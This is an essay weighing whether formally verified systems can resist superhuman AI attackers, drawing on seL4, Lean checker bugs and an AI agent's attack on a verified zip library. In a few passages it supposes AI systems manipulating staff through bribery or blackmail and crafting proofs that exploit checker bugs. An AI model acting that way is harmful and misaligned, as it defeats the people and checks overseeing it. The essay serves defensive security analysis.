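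Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, explains why lists do badly against intelligent attackers in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017). He imagines a program that reads one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of these, so random testing would never find any. An attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one directly.

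Yudkowsky illustrates the better approach with a file of passwords. One programmer encrypts the file and hides the decryption key elsewhere on the disk. The computer can still recover every password, so an attacker may trick it into doing so. Another programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password. An attacker who reads that file can't log in with the hashes, but can still guess weak passwords and check the guesses against them. Hashing removes the need to assume that nobody can read the file. Yudkowsky would still keep the file private, in case the hash turns out to have a weakness.

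Proving a property rules out every attack that would violate it, including attacks nobody has thought of, but the owner still has to think of every property that matters. seL4's developers knew that their confidentiality proof left out timing. An owner who doesn't know what their proof leaves out is in the same position as a programmer working from an incomplete list of attacks.

### The argument from what the model leaves out

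Yudkowsky accepts that if a system has no way to misbehave, the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter: "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". He thinks such systems are very hard to build, because attackers search parts of a system's behaviour that its builders never imagined. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* raises the same worry about minds smarter than the defender, which may find strategies the defender could not foresee.

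One reason to share the worry is that every proof is about a model. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on an Arm processor can't leak data to one another through registers or memory. Arm's manual lets chip makers choose the results of some instructions. The proof's model treats some of these cases as errors and gives others a fixed unknown value, which almost certainly matches no real chip.

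Murray and van Oorschot consider this gap harmless, because the manual is evidently meant to prevent such instructions from revealing anything a program couldn't otherwise read. That seems right if the chip maker follows the manual. But an attacker can buy the chip and run those instructions to find out what they do.

Specifications have gaps too. Tegmark and Omohundro give a lock that opens only with the correct key as one example of provable hardware. The lock would still meet that specification if a thief opened it with a stolen key. Their paper also reports that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. Even a computer proven to accept only the correct code would have accepted it from anyone who guessed it.

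There are some specifications that nobody can yet write. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that run only when given a proof of safety. Specifying that a memory write stays inside an array only involves relating two numbers, but whether a DNA sequence is harmless depends on what happens inside human bodies, which no existing model predicts well enough.

An attacker could also work through suppliers or staff. A buyer can check a proof on a laptop but can't easily check that the hardware matches the proof's description, down to its wiring. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to manipulate staff through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they would have secure hardware enforce the rules. That helps where staff would otherwise enforce them, but people still have to write the rules and decide when to change them, and those people could be manipulated too.

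The possibility of new physics is a weaker objection than it first seems, because Rowhammer and Spectre relied only on effects that engineers already knew about. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who raises this objection when he warns that a safety proof could lose its relevance the next time physicists revise their theories.

Defenders of the programme have replied by narrowing its claims. In a later online discussion, Omohundro argued for systems with a proof that a specified class of adversaries can't make them violate specified criteria, such as not leaking a cryptographic key. This is much easier to defend than a claim of safety from everything, and it is close to what seL4's developers already do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but thinks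 many papers substantially over-claim.

### Two inferences that don't work

The classes closed so far don't show that defenders will eventually close them all, because they aren't a fair sample. People closed SQL injection and buffer overflows because each has a general definition that a library or compiler can enforce, while flaws in a shop's refund rule have no such definition. The total number of classes isn't fixed either, since researchers define a new one when they notice a new pattern. In 1995, for example, nobody could have listed transient execution as a class to close.

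We know about Rowhammer and Spectre because they worked. Nobody keeps a list of systems that experts studied for months without finding anything, so these two attacks don't show that every system has a way in. Both also usually require the attacker to run a program on the target machine.

A system with a way in may still be safe if using it takes more resources than the result is worth to the attacker. Superhuman intelligence should make ways in easier to find, but it doesn't change how many times a memory row can be activated between two refreshes or give the attacker physical access to the machine.

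### What kind of failure the record contains

A flaw found after a class of vulnerability has been closed may mean that the proof or the mechanism was wrong, or only that an assumption was false. These cases can't be told apart if people add assumptions afterwards, because they can always say they assumed the mechanism worked. A fair test therefore counts only assumptions stated beforehand.

By that test, seL4 has had failed assumptions and gaps in coverage, but no known violation of a proved property while its assumptions held. The same is true of the CHERI theorem. Rust has a worse record, because its compiler has accepted safe code that corrupts memory. The escapes from CheriBSD's library compartments violated no proved property, because nobody had proved that the compartments could contain a malicious library.

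A test from April 2026 shows the pattern in lean-zip, a library for compressing and unpacking files. Ten AI agents wrote and proved it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the library by another AI agent. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code had proofs and give up. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory flaw in the verified code.

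The agent did find two flaws next to it. The code that reads archive headers had no theorems, and a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. A similar file exposed a fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round:

(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23

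The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads a far larger amount into them. Gerste found much the same mistake in database drivers.

The proofs may explain only part of the clean result. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that if lean-zip compresses data under a gigabyte, decompressing it returns the original. That theorem doesn't cover the files an attacker sends, which lean-zip never compressed. For those files, Lean's own memory safety probably explains much of the clean result.

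Three months later, a fault turned up in the checker itself. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it. According to skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the cause. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have made the checker accept any theorem. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, that made Lean mark a bogus proof as checked.

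These bugs violated the central guarantee of a proof assistant, so they count as broken mechanisms. They matter for any plan in which untrusted AI systems supply the proofs. The seL4 Foundation thinks an error in its own checker is very unlikely to matter, which is reasonable for proofs written by people who wanted true theorems. It is harder to build a checker that rejects proofs an attacker has designed to exploit its errors. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath system that has only 300 lines of Python, and a program that short is much easier to get right.

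### Which assumptions can an attacker defeat by thinking?

An attacker has to discover how an assumption can fail and then have the access needed to exploit the failure. Intelligence helps a great deal with discovery, but the attacker may still lack that access.

| Assumption | What discovery takes | What use takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code has no serious flaw | reading and testing the code | often just an input |
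| The specification says what the owner wants | reading the specification | permitted requests |
| The cipher has no shortcut | mathematics | a public key or some encrypted data |
| The proof checker rejects false proofs | reading and testing the checker | a chance to submit proofs |
| The chip behaves as the model predicts | experiments on a purchased copy | usually a program on the target |
| Nobody tampers with the device | experiments and equipment | somebody who can reach it |
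| Staff and suppliers are honest and careful | knowing whom to approach | a person who agrees or is fooled |
| No cosmic ray flips a bit | nothing | luck |

The first four rows are the most exposed to a superhuman attacker, because it could do all the work at a desk. The cipher is easy to overlook, but the ciphers in common use rely on problems that nobody has managed to solve quickly, and cryptographers have not proved that no quick solution exists.

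The lower rows offer more protection, but less than they seem to. An attacker that can't act physically can persuade or pay someone who can. The person behind the xz backdoor spent more than two years doing useful work to gain a maintainer's trust, and an AI system could attempt the same in hundreds of projects at once. Attackers can also learn to cause events that once depended on luck, as they did when Rowhammer let them cause memory errors on purpose.

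Defenders can eliminate some of the assumptions in the table. The seL4 Foundation says that in theory it could eliminate all its specific assumptions about assembly code, boot code and hardware management, and that other groups have already verified code of this kind. It adds that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

### Ten routes and a better attacker

Some invented numbers show why it matters which routes a defender closes. Suppose a system has ten independent routes in, and an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding by each. The chance of a breach is

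1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Closing five routes almost halves it:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Now a better attacker arrives and raises the chance on each of the other five to 20%:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

The closures still helped, because if all ten routes were open, each with a 20% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance would be 89%. But an owner who relied on the earlier figure of 4.9% would have badly underestimated the risk.

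The chance of a breach depends on which five routes the owner closed. Suppose the attacker's skill matters on only five of the original ten, such as flaws in code, while the others depend on access or luck and stay at 1%. Closing the five where skill matters leaves a 4.9% chance of a breach from either attacker, while closing the other five leaves the 67% chance from the more skilled one. Past incidents may lead the owner to close the wrong five, because they show which routes earlier attackers found easy.

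A design with one narrow interface changes the sum more drastically. Suppose the interface has a proof, so an attacker can succeed only if one of three assumptions fails: that the unproved code is sound, that nobody tampers with the device, and that the supplier is honest. At 1% each, the chance of a breach is 3.0%. If the better attacker raises only the chance of breaking the unproved code to 20%, it becomes

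1 − 0.8 × 0.99² = 22%

If the owner then proves that code too, the chance falls to 2.0% against either attacker. If the better attacker also has a 20% chance of getting to the device and a 20% chance of getting to the supplier, the overall chance is 49% before the extra proof and 36% after it.

Counting the routes is not enough if each is too likely to succeed. A 20% chance of success on a single route already exceeds a target of 10%, so the owner has to lower that chance or remove the route.

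### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation assumes that the routes are independent. Real routes often share a cause, and the effect depends on how the routes are arranged. If one stolen password opens all ten routes, they amount to a single route, and the chance of a breach is about 1% rather than 9.6%. If the attacker must instead defeat every one of several layers, a shared cause makes a breach more likely.

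Yudkowsky's dialogue has an example of this, in which a programmer hides seven keys in different places on a disk. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But someone who has read two of the keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly and will get the other five the same way, so the true chance is closer to 10%.

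Lean's bug in July provided a real case. A separate checker called nanoda did not have the same fault, so an honest mistake would be unlikely to get past both checkers. But Kumar showed that an attacker could deliberately construct a single proof that exploited both the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Attackers also shift their effort. If closing five routes gives them time to double their chance on each of the others, from 1% to 2%, their total chance goes back to 9.6% without any gain in ability. The risk also builds up over time, so a 4.9% chance each year becomes 39% over ten years.

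The sum also leaves out combinations of small flaws. Twelve flaws that are harmless alone form 66 pairs and 220 triples, any of which might be dangerous. A human tester will examine a few of these combinations, but an AI system could examine them all.

Finally, the owner counted only the ten routes they knew about. A better attacker may find an eleventh, and the owner has no formula for the probability of that. A narrow interface doesn't solve this problem, but it gives the owner a much smaller system to search.

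### An office network and a signing device

An imaginary company makes the two positions easier to compare. It has 2,000 employees, ordinary laptops, Linux servers, cloud accounts and several dozen suppliers. It also owns a small device that holds the private key for signing its software updates. The device runs the fully verified 32-bit Arm version of seL4 on one core. It has no hardware that accesses memory directly and runs no outside programs. It receives a 32-byte hash of an update through one cable and, after an employee presses a button, sends back a signature.

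| Target | Prediction if closure is possible | Prediction if another way always exists |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | a superhuman attacker gets in | the same |
| Signing device, through the cable only | the key stays inside, however capable the attacker | the key eventually leaks through some effect nobody specified |
| Signing device, through staff and suppliers | the attacker may obtain false signatures | the same |

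Neither side expects the office network to keep out a superhuman attacker. Heiser counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux alone, and the network has many other ways in. The two sides differ only on the attack through the cable.

An optimist would design the device so that little can leak. The time a signature takes may depend on the key, so the device would always answer a fixed time after each request, as in time protection. The voltage on the cable might also vary slightly with the processor's work, so the designer could use an optical link instead. A doubter would reply that the designer is closing leaks one at a time from a list, and that the list may go on beyond timing and voltage.

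The designer can do better by allowing only one signature of known length to cross the link, at a fixed moment, and by fixing how the device computes it. Any leak through the link then has to be in the signature itself. If the assumptions hold, the attacker has to break the mathematics of the signature. I expect a doubter to question those assumptions, starting with the code that computes signatures, which the seL4 proof doesn't cover.

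Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, partly supports the optimist. It says that the builders of a very simple system might manage by looking up standard protections and using well-checked software, while the builders of a novel system have to invent their own best practices. The signing device is much closer to the simple system.

However, the company wants customers to receive only genuine updates, and keeping the key secret doesn't ensure that. An attacker who controls the office network can replace an update before the network sends its hash to the device. The employee will press the button as usual, the device will work as designed, and customers will install the attacker's program.

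The device still limits the damage. The attacker can't take the key away and sign programs for years, because every false update needs another press of the button. If the device signs at most one update a day, an attacker who goes undetected for a month gets about 30 signatures, and the company can stop the signing by unplugging the cable. The company could also build each update on two separately managed machines and sign only if the results match, which would force the attacker to compromise both machines or the source code.

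The company could test the prediction about the cable by giving strong AI systems the source code, several copies of the device and a few months, then letting them attack the real one only through the cable. If they extracted the key while the stated assumptions held, the claim of closure would be false. If they got it through an effect outside the model, the doubters' prediction would be right for this device. If they failed, that would be good evidence about attackers at that level but much weaker evidence about more capable ones.
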